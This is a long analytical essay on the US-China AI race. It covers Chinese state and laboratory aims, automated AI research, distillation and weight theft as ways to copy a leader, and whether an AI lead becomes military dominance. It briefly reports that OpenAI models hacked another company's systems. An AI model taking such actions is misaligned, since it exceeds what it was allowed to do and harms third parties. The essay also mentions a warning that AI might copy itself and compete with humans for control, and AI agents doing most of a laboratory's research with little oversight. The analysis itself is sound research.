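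Anthropic used the race with China to argue for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia used it to argue for looser ones, so corporate interest alone can't explain which policy Washington chose. The article also has a possible conflict of interest, because Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funded two research organizations that the article credits with shaping Biden's policy. The author discloses this, and her criticism of that network makes her account somewhat more credible.

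Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further in a separate essay that Rendall and colleagues quote, writing that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". But a claim can be true even if a company profits from it, so his conclusion depends on evidence from China.

### What the Party leadership wants

Xi Jinping has said AI will determine whether China can compete globally, and he has pushed for an AI industry that does not depend on foreign suppliers, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Mint. At an AI conference in July 2026, he said AI should always remain under human control and criticized countries that stretch the idea of national security, an apparent reference to American chip controls.

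These statements show that Xi wants China to be strong in AI and independent of the United States, but they don't mention reaching a particular level of AI first. Similarly, AI Plus, the government's main AI program, focuses on adoption and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says that China will "explore development paths" for general AI, but gives no target or date for it. The usual Chinese term for AGI is also milder, translating more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

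Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and saw current methods as a promising step, but probably not enough to reach it. If the leadership shares that view, it has little reason to sacrifice other goals for a lead of a few months.

But a plan for adoption can also support work at the frontier. AI Plus covers scientific research as well as factories and public services. According to a summary by the translator David Cowhig (2026), its science program includes automated research and engineering. Better research automation could help Chinese laboratories build systems that improve other AI systems, even if the officials who wrote the plan were thinking about new materials and medicines.

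### What the ministries want

Chinese ministries have different jobs and describe AI accordingly. The National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning body, has compared it to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The Ministry of State Security, which runs civilian intelligence, describes it in terms of threats. Its minister, Chen Yixin, published an article on 13 September 2026 that people often cite as proof that China is racing. In it, he called AI the "core engine" of a new technological revolution and a new arena for rivalry among major powers.

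Most of Chen's article is about defense. He warned that hostile forces could use AI to spread rumors, attack infrastructure and steal secrets, and that leading countries could use controls and closed systems to hold others back. He named no countries, according to TechRadar. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) notes that he saw the risks mainly in terms of political control, technological independence and foreign threats. He also called for a national system to control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Chen's article is good evidence that a senior official sees AI as a contest with the United States, but poor evidence of a plan to reach AGI first, which other parts of the government would carry out in any case.

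Chen had been more explicit about military competition in an April editorial, which described military uses of AI as a key front in great-power rivalry, according to MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026). The editorial appeared during a conflict involving the United States, Israel and Iran, which Trivium China believes had unsettled Beijing (*China's spy chief lays out threat landscape*, 2026). Triolo, however, wrote in 2025 that the companies building China's best models had little or no connection with the military, though he offered no evidence. Even large military demand would be weak evidence of an AGI race, because an army can buy AI for drones, targeting and intelligence analysis without believing that one general system will decide the contest.

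In 2025 the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, warned that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence, copy itself and compete with humans for control. So Chinese officials know the arguments about superintelligence, and ignorance is unlikely to be why they leave it out of economic plans. They have also refused to slow down. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in September 2026, a foreign ministry spokesman dismissed such American appeals as "fearmongering" and part of a Cold War strategy for holding back a rival.

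The clearest case of official urgency followed the release of Mythos Preview. Mint reports that the Chinese government reacted with alarm and pushed Chinese companies to match the model's ability to find security flaws. Z.AI, a Beijing laboratory formerly called Zhipu, said in August that it had done so, but no independent test has confirmed the claim. The episode shows that the state, like a determined follower, will press companies to reproduce a dangerous ability once Americans have it.

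### What the laboratories want

Some private laboratories have the goal that Washington attributes to the Chinese state. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's main objective. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that DeepSeek also talks about trying to achieve AGI. He added that Chinese policymakers and the industry as a whole focused more on efficient models, adoption and robots.

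Z.AI has gone furthest. In July 2026 its co-founder Tang Jie told employees that the company would spend the next two years on the "Touch High Project", an effort to build AI systems that can improve themselves. Such self-improvement is the mechanism behind an intelligence explosion, and the schedule resembles American ones. Tang also promised "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars for research into how AI makes decisions. Most of the published arguments that China is not racing, including the Transformer article and the essay by Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, predate the project, so they need some updating.

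People in China who talk about AGI are not all pursuing the same thing. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI. He and the computer scientist Andrew Yao think that true AGI must have a body and act in the physical world. Engineers at leading Chinese laboratories told the Wall Street Journal that they were still months or more behind the Americans, and some considered an existential threat too distant to worry about. Companies in both China and the United States also have reasons to exaggerate their ambitions, because promising AGI can attract investors and researchers more easily than promising better customer service.

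### What the H200 decision suggests

China's choices about scarce chips are better evidence of its aims than speeches are, because those choices require giving something up. Beijing made companies seek approval to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, and Nvidia had still sold none in China by spring 2026. A government that expected AGI within two years, and expected the winner to dominate, would have had a strong reason to let its laboratories buy as many as they could.

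John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, argues in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* that China is "so desperate" to acquire American chip designs because AI is transformative. His description fits the companies that rented or smuggled chips better than it fits the state, whose officials were obstructing legal purchases. Laboratories want the best chip available now, but the government also wants Chinese chipmakers to have customers.

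That second aim limits what we can infer from the H200 decision. Each order for an American chip is one that Huawei or another Chinese supplier may lose, and Washington had already shown with the H20 that it could cut off supply without much warning. A government preparing for a contest of 10 or 15 years might therefore refuse good foreign chips to build its own industry. The decision is fairly strong evidence that China is not racing to build AGI in the next few years, but almost no evidence against a longer effort to achieve supremacy. Chinese customers also bought some licensed Nvidia products later, so the restrictions were never total.

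Rendall and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the United States, arguing that its willingness to sell H200s suggests it was not consistently racing either. Both governments put commercial or industrial aims ahead of developing AI as fast as possible.

Transformer also cites as evidence that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralize compute, which it calls a necessary condition for a serious, large-scale, state-led AGI effort. Chips scattered among many companies indeed cannot easily support one huge training run. But the US government has not pooled its companies' chips either, and the leading American laboratories are still trying to build AGI. If private companies count as competitors on the American side, they should count on the Chinese side too. By that standard, China has several competitors that started behind with fewer chips, and its government has not yet fully backed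 any of them.

### Why a follower's stated aims can mislead

A country that is behind has good reasons to hide an attempt to get ahead. An announced sprint would help Americans who want tighter export controls, and it might frighten the leader into moving faster. Modest official plans are therefore weak evidence of modest aims. Suppose an observer starts with a 30 percent probability that Beijing is secretly racing to AGI, and thinks that plans without an AGI target would appear 70 percent of the time if it were racing and 95 percent of the time if it were not. After reading such plans, the observer should put the probability at

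0.3 × 0.7 / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 0.24

This is only a small change. Now suppose the same observer looks for a large concentration of chips under state direction, and believes that outsiders would miss it 30 percent of the time if Beijing were racing. Finding none would lower the observer's estimate that Beijing is racing from 30 percent to about 11 percent. The inputs are invented, but in general, evidence counts for more when a racing state would find it hard to fake.

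Even if China is not concealing its aims, they can change. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says a strategy of widespread AI use suits China's strong industry and its shortage of advanced chips. Chan also attributes the Chinese approach partly to limited compute and capital. If scarcity helps explain China's restraint, a large supply of good domestic chips could weaken that restraint.

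Fear could have the same effect sooner. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence but may feel compelled to if the American story takes hold. In *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) describe how such a story can reinforce itself. They compared how officials and internet users in both countries discussed DeepSeek's R1 model after January 2025. American officials took its Nvidia chips as a sign that export controls had leaked and more were needed, while Chinese state media took them as proof that a blockade had failed and China needed to be more self-reliant. Each government's response then gave the other new evidence of hostility.

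The state news agency Xinhua celebrated R1 as having put China in the lead, with the United States following, which counts against the claim that Americans alone created the race. In mid-2026, OpenAI reported that influence operations linked to China were targeting American debates about AI. Rosen (2026), in *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate*, interprets these operations as an attempt to sway arguments over data centers. Such a campaign would suit a country trying to catch up, but OpenAI, which reported the operations, has its own interest in seeing data centers built. Interference alone also would not show which kind of AI Beijing was trying to build first.

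### What would show that Beijing had begun to race

The most convincing sign that China is trying to be first would be the government taking computing capacity from Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies that need it to serve customers, and giving it to one or two laboratories for training. It would then be accepting an immediate economic loss for the sake of speed. Letting companies buy foreign chips without restriction, even at Huawei's expense, would also be evidence of this. Either step would be hard to hide from chip suppliers and from the companies that lost capacity.

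Secrecy would be another sign. Rendall and colleagues observe that neither country has yet imposed as much secrecy and control over technology as there was in the nuclear arms race. An official order to stop publishing model weights and research methods would be a clear break with Beijing's support for open models. A laboratory's own decision to keep a model private would be much weaker evidence, since it might just want to charge customers for access. A deadline for AGI in a national plan would also be significant, although a government trying to hide its effort would leave it out.

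Z.AI's two-year program on self-improving AI could provide an early test of whether China is racing. Z.AI is a private company with limited chips, and it could announce such a program whether or not China's leadership cares about it. If the state gives the program a large share of China's best chips before it ends in 2028, it will be much harder to argue that China is not racing.

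## Whether a lead grows or shrinks

The second of the five steps is that the lead lasts or grows. If AI systems can do AI research, the country with the best systems may improve them faster and widen its lead. But a follower can copy, which usually takes less time and money than inventing.

A simple formula shows how acceleration would work. Measure progress in months at the pace the field has kept so far. If the leader then moves at s times that old pace and the follower at f times, a lead of L months becomes

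L + (s − f)t

after t months. Take a lead of four months, a leader who triples its pace and a follower who doesn't speed up at all. After a year the lead is 4 + (3 − 1) × 12 = 28 months of old-pace progress, so the follower would need more than two years to reach the point where the leader already stands.

The follower's pace matters just as much. If it doubles while the leader's triples, the gap after a year is 16 months of progress at the old pace, which the follower can cover in eight months.

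If the follower can copy any advance within C months, the lead in calendar time cannot exceed C months, whatever s is. With C at six months, the 28-month lead in the example could not build up. But a leader moving at three times the old pace makes 18 months of old-pace progress in six months, so a six-month lead would mean a much larger gap in ability than it does now.

### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

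Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out the hypothesis that future AI systems might handle the whole cycle of AI development, from choosing research questions to testing new models, and so speed up their own improvement. A better algorithm produces a more capable model from the same chips, and that model helps find the next algorithm. The leader benefits first because it can use a new model in its own research before anyone else has access.

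The most detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it is based on the number of lines, regardless of quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller.

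Claude has improved most at tasks with a clear score. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

In a harder experiment, Claude agents looked for ways to let a weak model supervise a stronger one. Researchers measured how much of the gap each method closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

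Choosing what to work on is still mainly a human skill. Anthropic tested Claude on this skill using 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course. Claude suggested the next step, and another copy of Claude judged the answers. Mythos Preview beat the human choice 64 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the best model of November 2025. Because the test included only moments when the researcher had chosen badly, it shows that the models are improving but can't show that they have better judgment than people.

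A newer index covers all of Anthropic's research and development. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February 2026. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

These figures describe parts of the research process, and the whole can speed up much less than the parts. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which the company calls an example of Amdahl's law. Under that law, if a share p of the work goes k times faster, the whole goes faster by a factor of

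1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

If writing code took up half the time spent on AI research and became eight times faster, research as a whole would go about 1.8 times faster. Even instant coding would only double the pace. The one-half share is an assumption, but whenever AI speeds up only one task, the time spent on the others limits the overall gain.

Test scores don't yet show a large acceleration either. If the leaders' pace had tripled, the top score on Epoch's index would be rising by more than 40 points a year instead of about 14. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch dates the current, faster trend to early 2024. That was a year before Anthropic released its coding agent, so AI-written code is unlikely to have caused the change. Todd concludes that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much.

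### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate how strong the effect of AI on AI research would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more staff, chips or other outside inputs. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It requires

r × e × c > 1

Here r is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1 percent more research effort, e is the proportional gain in research effort from a model that scores one point higher on the ECI, and c converts gains in efficiency into ECI points. Algorithmic efficiency is higher when a laboratory needs less computing to train a model of a given ability.

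They estimate r at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year while laboratories have also roughly tripled their staff and their chips for experiments. They put c at about 6.5, so a 1 percent gain in efficiency adds 0.065 ECI points. This means e must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional ECI point would have to make research at least about 15 percent more productive.

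The gain so far appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its coding agent in February 2025. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff estimated, the gain per point was 4^(1/16) − 1, or about 9 percent. Meeting the threshold would have required roughly a ninefold rise. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold estimate is too high, but they think the gain per point is increasing, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

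Their calculation is rough, as they acknowledge. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how spending divides among researchers, experiments and AI agents, and the estimate of algorithmic progress dates from 2024. They cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. They count this as evidence for acceleration, because it suggests OpenAI finds AI researchers much more useful than before. But it could also mean that research effort is growing much faster than algorithms are improving. In that case, r would be below 1 and the threshold would be above 15 percent.

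A lead can grow without crossing the threshold. AI that makes research 50 percent faster would add six months to the lead over a year if the follower got no such help, even if the leader had to keep buying chips to maintain the pace. On this evidence, such a modest increase is much more likely in the next year or two than the tripling in the first example.

Chinese laboratories have coding agents too, so the gap widens only if American laboratories get more out of theirs. The main reason to expect this is that American laboratories have more compute. About 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside its final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Agents add little if they produce ideas faster than a laboratory can test them, and they also need chips to run. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents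 running at any time in August 2026, Raj reports. A laboratory with equally good software but far fewer chips could not run that many.

Cunningham and colleagues also cite work suggesting that new methods for the first stage of training have raised efficiency 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. If so, the same idea helps a laboratory more when it has more chips.

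Forecasts of a large acceleration in AI progress vary widely. In an August 2025 survey by METR, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance, and the median superforecaster 8 percent, that growth in effective compute (chips and algorithms combined) would triple by 2029. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, warns that existing evidence is too poor to forecast automated research and that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. AI companies hold the best indicators and choose what to release. An American lead could therefore begin to grow quickly without Washington or Beijing knowing at first.

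The leader can also slow down. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after its models hacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. During such a pause, s falls, and the lead shrinks unless the follower pauses too.

### What distillation transfers

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is the best-documented way Chinese laboratories learn from American ones. American companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

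Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the laboratories bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic counted over 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. The laboratories concentrated on coding, the use of software tools and multi-step reasoning. DeepSeek sometimes asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step, which is useful material for training a reasoning model.

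The MiniMax case shows how fast copying can begin. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. MiniMax still had to collect the new model's answers and train on them.

Most of the evidence for these accusations comes from the companies making them. Anthropic says that it identified the laboratories from technical records of the requests and that other companies confirmed some of its findings. According to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and harvested its models' answers.

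*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, adds evidence from outside American companies. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents and found that distillation had spread from universities into ordinary industrial use. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen on the resulting 10,750 examples. Much of this work was done openly, and it was aimed more at cheap models for particular jobs than at frontier models.

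When Americans raised distillation at a July 2026 meeting in Chengdu, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. According to The Straits Times, they said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. Distillation itself is not illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions that month over covert, industrial-scale distillation.

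The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The evidence only partly supports the American view. DeepSeek accounted for about 1 percent of the exchanges Anthropic counted, which is unlikely to explain much of its progress, although it may have taken more from OpenAI. The evidence is stronger for Moonshot. Anthropic accused it in February of extracting skill at coding and agent tasks, and in July Moonshot's Kimi K3 proved strongest in those areas and far behind in advanced mathematics and hacking. Distillation would produce this pattern, but so would training models for the tasks customers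 pay for.

Distillation is better at shrinking a lead than at reversing one. According to The Straits Times, it cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong warned that relying on it too heavily could leave Chinese developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

Whether a lead grows or shrinks also depends on who has access to the leading models. Nobody can distill a model that its developer keeps private, so an American company can delay copying by holding a model back, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But a company earns little from a model it doesn't sell, and it needs revenue to train the next one.

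Anthropic says Chinese laboratories also use American models as tools in their own research. This speeds up that research whether or not the laboratories train on the models' answers.

### Stolen weights and secrets

A thief who obtained a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would erase the developer's lead on that model as soon as they installed the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the research organization RAND, identifies 38 kinds of attack on weights and proposes five levels of protection, the highest of which could withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

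Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any AI advantage short-lived. Theft of model weights is harder to assess than distillation because the victim may not notice and the thief has no reason to announce it. Trends in test scores are little help in detecting it, since a laboratory with stolen weights could release a weaker model and keep the stolen one private.

Stolen weights would be most valuable during an intelligence explosion, when the model is a capable AI researcher and could speed up the thief's own progress. But the weights don't include the methods for training the next model, and they would soon be out of date. If the leader were moving at three times its earlier pace, after six months a stolen model would be behind by what used to be a year and a half of progress. The thief would have to steal again or use the model to catch up, and using it for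 research takes many chips.

Secrets about training methods stay useful longer than stolen model weights. A short description of a technique can save a rival months of failed experiments, and it is much easier to steal than a very large file. AI could help both attackers and defenders. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview and its users found more than 10,000 serious software flaws in the first weeks of its restricted release. An attacker could use a similar model to look for the same kind of flaw in a laboratory's systems.

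### Papers, people and open weights

Chinese laboratories can learn much of what they need without breaking any rule. From a published paper, competitors can learn that a method works and how to start using it. Even when a company keeps the method secret, rivals can see from a successful product which direction is worth pursuing. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 four months after OpenAI introduced the first such models.

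Publication also helps the United States, because American laboratories can study Chinese papers and open-weight models. If American companies publish less while Chinese ones keep publishing, the exchange will favor the United States.

People who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them, especially about which experiments failed. The leading laboratories grew their staff two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, according to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite. With that much hiring, many people know each secret, and some of them will leave for competitors. Most of those moves are probably between American companies and narrow only one laboratory's lead, but a researcher who returns to China also narrows the United States' lead.

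An open-weight release gives everyone a complete model legally and immediately, so C is zero for that model. Such releases currently do little to help China catch up with the United States, because the best American models are closed. Chinese open models are more useful to American startups, third countries and other Chinese laboratories. A Chinese company can build on a rival's open model instead of paying to train one from scratch, which saves China scarce chips.

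Open models have fallen further behind closed ones, however. Stanford HAI found that the best closed model led the best open one by 3.3 percent in March 2026, up from 0.5 percent in August 2024. If a leading American company published its best model, the United States would immediately lose its lead in that model's abilities, and controls on chips could not prevent this.

### What a shortage of chips would close

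The channels differ in what they give a follower and in how much of it a follower without enough chips can use.

| Channel | What the follower gets | Effect of a chip shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Selected skills of a model on the market | Smaller and slower training runs |
| Stolen weights | One complete model | Fewer copies running at once |
| Papers and former staff | Methods, and knowledge of what failed | Fewer experiments to adapt them |
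| Open weights | One complete model, legally | Less use at scale |

A shortage of computing power limits what the follower can do with what it has copied, but it leaves all of these channels open. Anthropic says that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, and cites this as a reason for tighter controls. It is probably right about attempts to copy frontier models. But a shortage also makes distillation more attractive. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appealed to developers short of computing power because they could reuse the result of one expensive query. Controls that make training harder may lead more companies to copy, unless American laboratories get better at detecting it.

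A chip shortage matters most when copying one model isn't enough to catch up. To keep pace with an accelerating leader, a follower would need chips to run thousands of research agents and test their ideas, and stolen files or published papers can't substitute for those chips. Chip controls would therefore matter more than they do now if AI did most AI research.

### Whether a lead of 12 to 24 months is within reach

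Anthropic claims that it "may be possible to lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months if the United States closes the loopholes in its chip controls and curbs distillation. In Anthropic's favorable scenario, China would not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030.

Lengthening the lead takes a smaller change in pace than one might expect. Suppose the lead is now six months and Chinese laboratories keep to the old pace. American progress would have to run at 1.25 times the old pace for the lead to reach 12 months in two years, and at 1.75 times for it to reach 24 months. If American progress instead stayed at the old pace, Chinese progress would have to fall to about 83 percent of that pace for a 12-month lead, and to about 63 percent for a 24-month lead.

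All of this assumes that copying does not limit the lead first, but past experience suggests it would. The gap in Epoch's data peaked at 14 months in May 2024 and has since stayed under a year, although American companies have spent far more on chips than their Chinese rivals.

Anthropic can fairly reply that the record predates the changes it proposes and so can't refute the claim. But after those changes, followers could still draw on papers, former staff and the example of successful products, which were enough to help one follower before anyone accused it of distilling Claude. The claim also depends on several policies working at once, including better protection against theft, which Anthropic's paper discusses much less than chips and distillation.

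A lead of about 12 months is plausible if Washington enforces the rules it announced in November 2026 and AI gives American research even a moderate speed advantage. A 24-month lead would probably require either an acceleration that existing measurements don't show or a collapse in Chinese progress. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from the public, is an early test. If a Chinese model equals it on independent tests before April 2027, even a model withheld from the public will have led by less than a year.

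## Whether a technical lead becomes military dominance

A 12-month lead in AI would change the balance of power only if the leader could turn it into weapons, or other means of force, that a rival could not counter in time. People who think this is possible often have in mind a "decisive strategic advantage". Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, used the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. A much smaller advantage could still let a country win a war it would otherwise have lost.

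### The argument for a decisive advantage

Bostrom's argument begins with the speed of takeoff, the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence. If takeoff takes decades, several projects will go through it together, and none will get far enough ahead to dominate. If it takes days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before the second begins. *Superintelligence 7* (Grace 2014) adds that a somewhat slower takeoff can also leave one project dominant if progress accelerates on the way. In Bostrom's example, a project takes nine months to get from human level to the point where the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach superintelligence. When the leader finishes, a rival that started six months later is still three months from the point where its own AI does most of that work.

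Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objects in a guest contribution to Grace's post that new technologies usually spread before a small group can use them to dominate. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. This is a good reason to doubt that one laboratory could take over by itself, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a country could. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so it could match all other countries combined by tripling its output.

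Leopold Aschenbrenner describes how such a lead would become military power in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). His argument has four premises:

1. Superintelligence would do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, who would fit a century of military progress into less than a decade.
2. Robot factories would build the resulting weapons in enormous numbers.
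3. A lead of one to three years in superintelligence would therefore become a lead of decades in weapons.
4. A lead of decades in weapons would defeat any opponent, even one with nuclear weapons.

Aschenbrenner's main evidence for the last premise is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in, but the American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years.

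If a century of progress takes a decade, weapons advance by ten years in each calendar year. A gap of 20 to 30 years, as in the Gulf War, would then require a lead of two to three years. The American lead of four to eight months in mid-2026 would amount to three to seven years of weapons development, and a 12-month lead to ten. For a six-month lead to produce a 20-year gap, military technology would have to advance 40 times as fast as usual. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months might be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion, but his argument for this relies on superhuman hacking, small drone swarms and new biological weapons, and the Gulf War offers little evidence about these.

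The Gulf War also had a limited aim. The coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years. In *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz argues that great superiority is often not enough to subjugate a weaker country, and cites American failures in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. These examples are persuasive evidence against the idea that the United States could use AI to make its values prevail everywhere. They are weaker evidence about disarmament, because a country that could destroy a rival's weapons would not need to govern its people. Mateusz also separates two claims that advocates of racing tend to merge: that some possible AI would give a superpower a decisive advantage, and that the United States could build it soon enough to justify the effort.

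### The time a rival has to respond

A rival doesn't need to match a new weapon if it can find a way around it. Suppose the leader needs D months to field a weapon, the rival learns of it after s months, and the rival then needs c months to put a countermeasure in place. The leader can use the weapon unopposed for

s + c − D

months. Take a network of sensors for tracking submarines that needs 36 months to build. If the rival notices after 12 months and needs 18 to change its patrols and deploy decoys, the result is −6, so the countermeasure is ready half a year before the network. Now take a cyber weapon that is ready after one month. If the rival discovers it in month three and needs another month for repairs, the leader has three months to use it. The numbers are invented, but they show why a short lead in AI is more useful for hacking than for anything a country has to manufacture.

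Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to make D much smaller. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, doubts this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He accepts that AI might produce brilliant ideas for a drone swarm. But somebody would still have to build factories, and an army would have to learn to use the drones, which takes thousands of decisions by people with different goals and knowledge. Robots could eventually replace many of those people, but the leader would first have to build the robots, and its lead might run out before it had enough of them.

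### Why nuclear weapons are the hardest case

China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so an AI advantage that worked only against non-nuclear countries would not give either dominance over the other. Fearon thinks nuclear weapons changed international politics more by letting a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army than by their destructive power. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it very hard for anyone to invade. American superiority in warheads, tanks and wealth hasn't changed this, and Fearon sees no reason why a further increase in wealth from AI would.

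He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, in which size and skill decide the outcome, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about what is at stake may outbid a stronger opponent. To escape this bidding, a country needs to destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons before launch or stop nearly all of them afterwards. One way to attempt to destroy them before launch is to sabotage the rival's command system.

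**Submarines and mobile launchers.** Nuclear powers hide weapons on submarines and trucks so that some will survive a surprise attack. Aschenbrenner expects better sensors and analysis to find even today's quietest submarines. He also imagines millions or billions of mouse-sized drones that would slip into a rival country, find its nuclear forces and sabotage them.

Fearon answers that the attacker would have to find and destroy everything at almost the same moment, including bombers in the air and warheads in buried stores. The attack would depend on many thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions, so even a superintelligence could not reliably estimate the attack's chance of success. The defender could also add decoys and move weapons at random. A colleague suggested to Fearon that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China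 could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters cannot go.

A calculation shows how demanding the attacker's task is. If a rival has 200 separately hidden weapons and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

To have a 95 percent chance of destroying all the weapons, the attacker would need to succeed against each one about 99.97 percent of the time. This assumes that the attempts succeed or fail independently. A common weakness would help the attacker a great deal, because a single flaw in the software of every launcher, for example, might disable them all at once.

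Fearon also relies on work by Edward Geist, who argues that it may be impossible for any computer to find every weapon by combining data from many sensors if the defender uses deception well. This argument isn't conclusive, because many problems that no computer can solve exactly have good approximate solutions, and better AI might find them. But the approximation would have to be extremely good, since a few missed weapons could destroy several cities.

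Aschenbrenner thinks robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He points to Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies reported intercepting 99 percent of about 300 drones and missiles. But at that interception rate, three of 300 weapons would get through. Israel could tolerate that if the warheads were conventional, but three nuclear warheads could destroy three cities.

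An opponent could also choose weapons that are harder to stop. Fearon lists hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably, weapons that travel part of the way in orbit, and cheap decoys. He notes that worry about American missile defense seems to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo. Even perfect missile defense would not stop a small nuclear device smuggled in along a drug route. AI might help customs officers find such devices, but they would have to find all of them.

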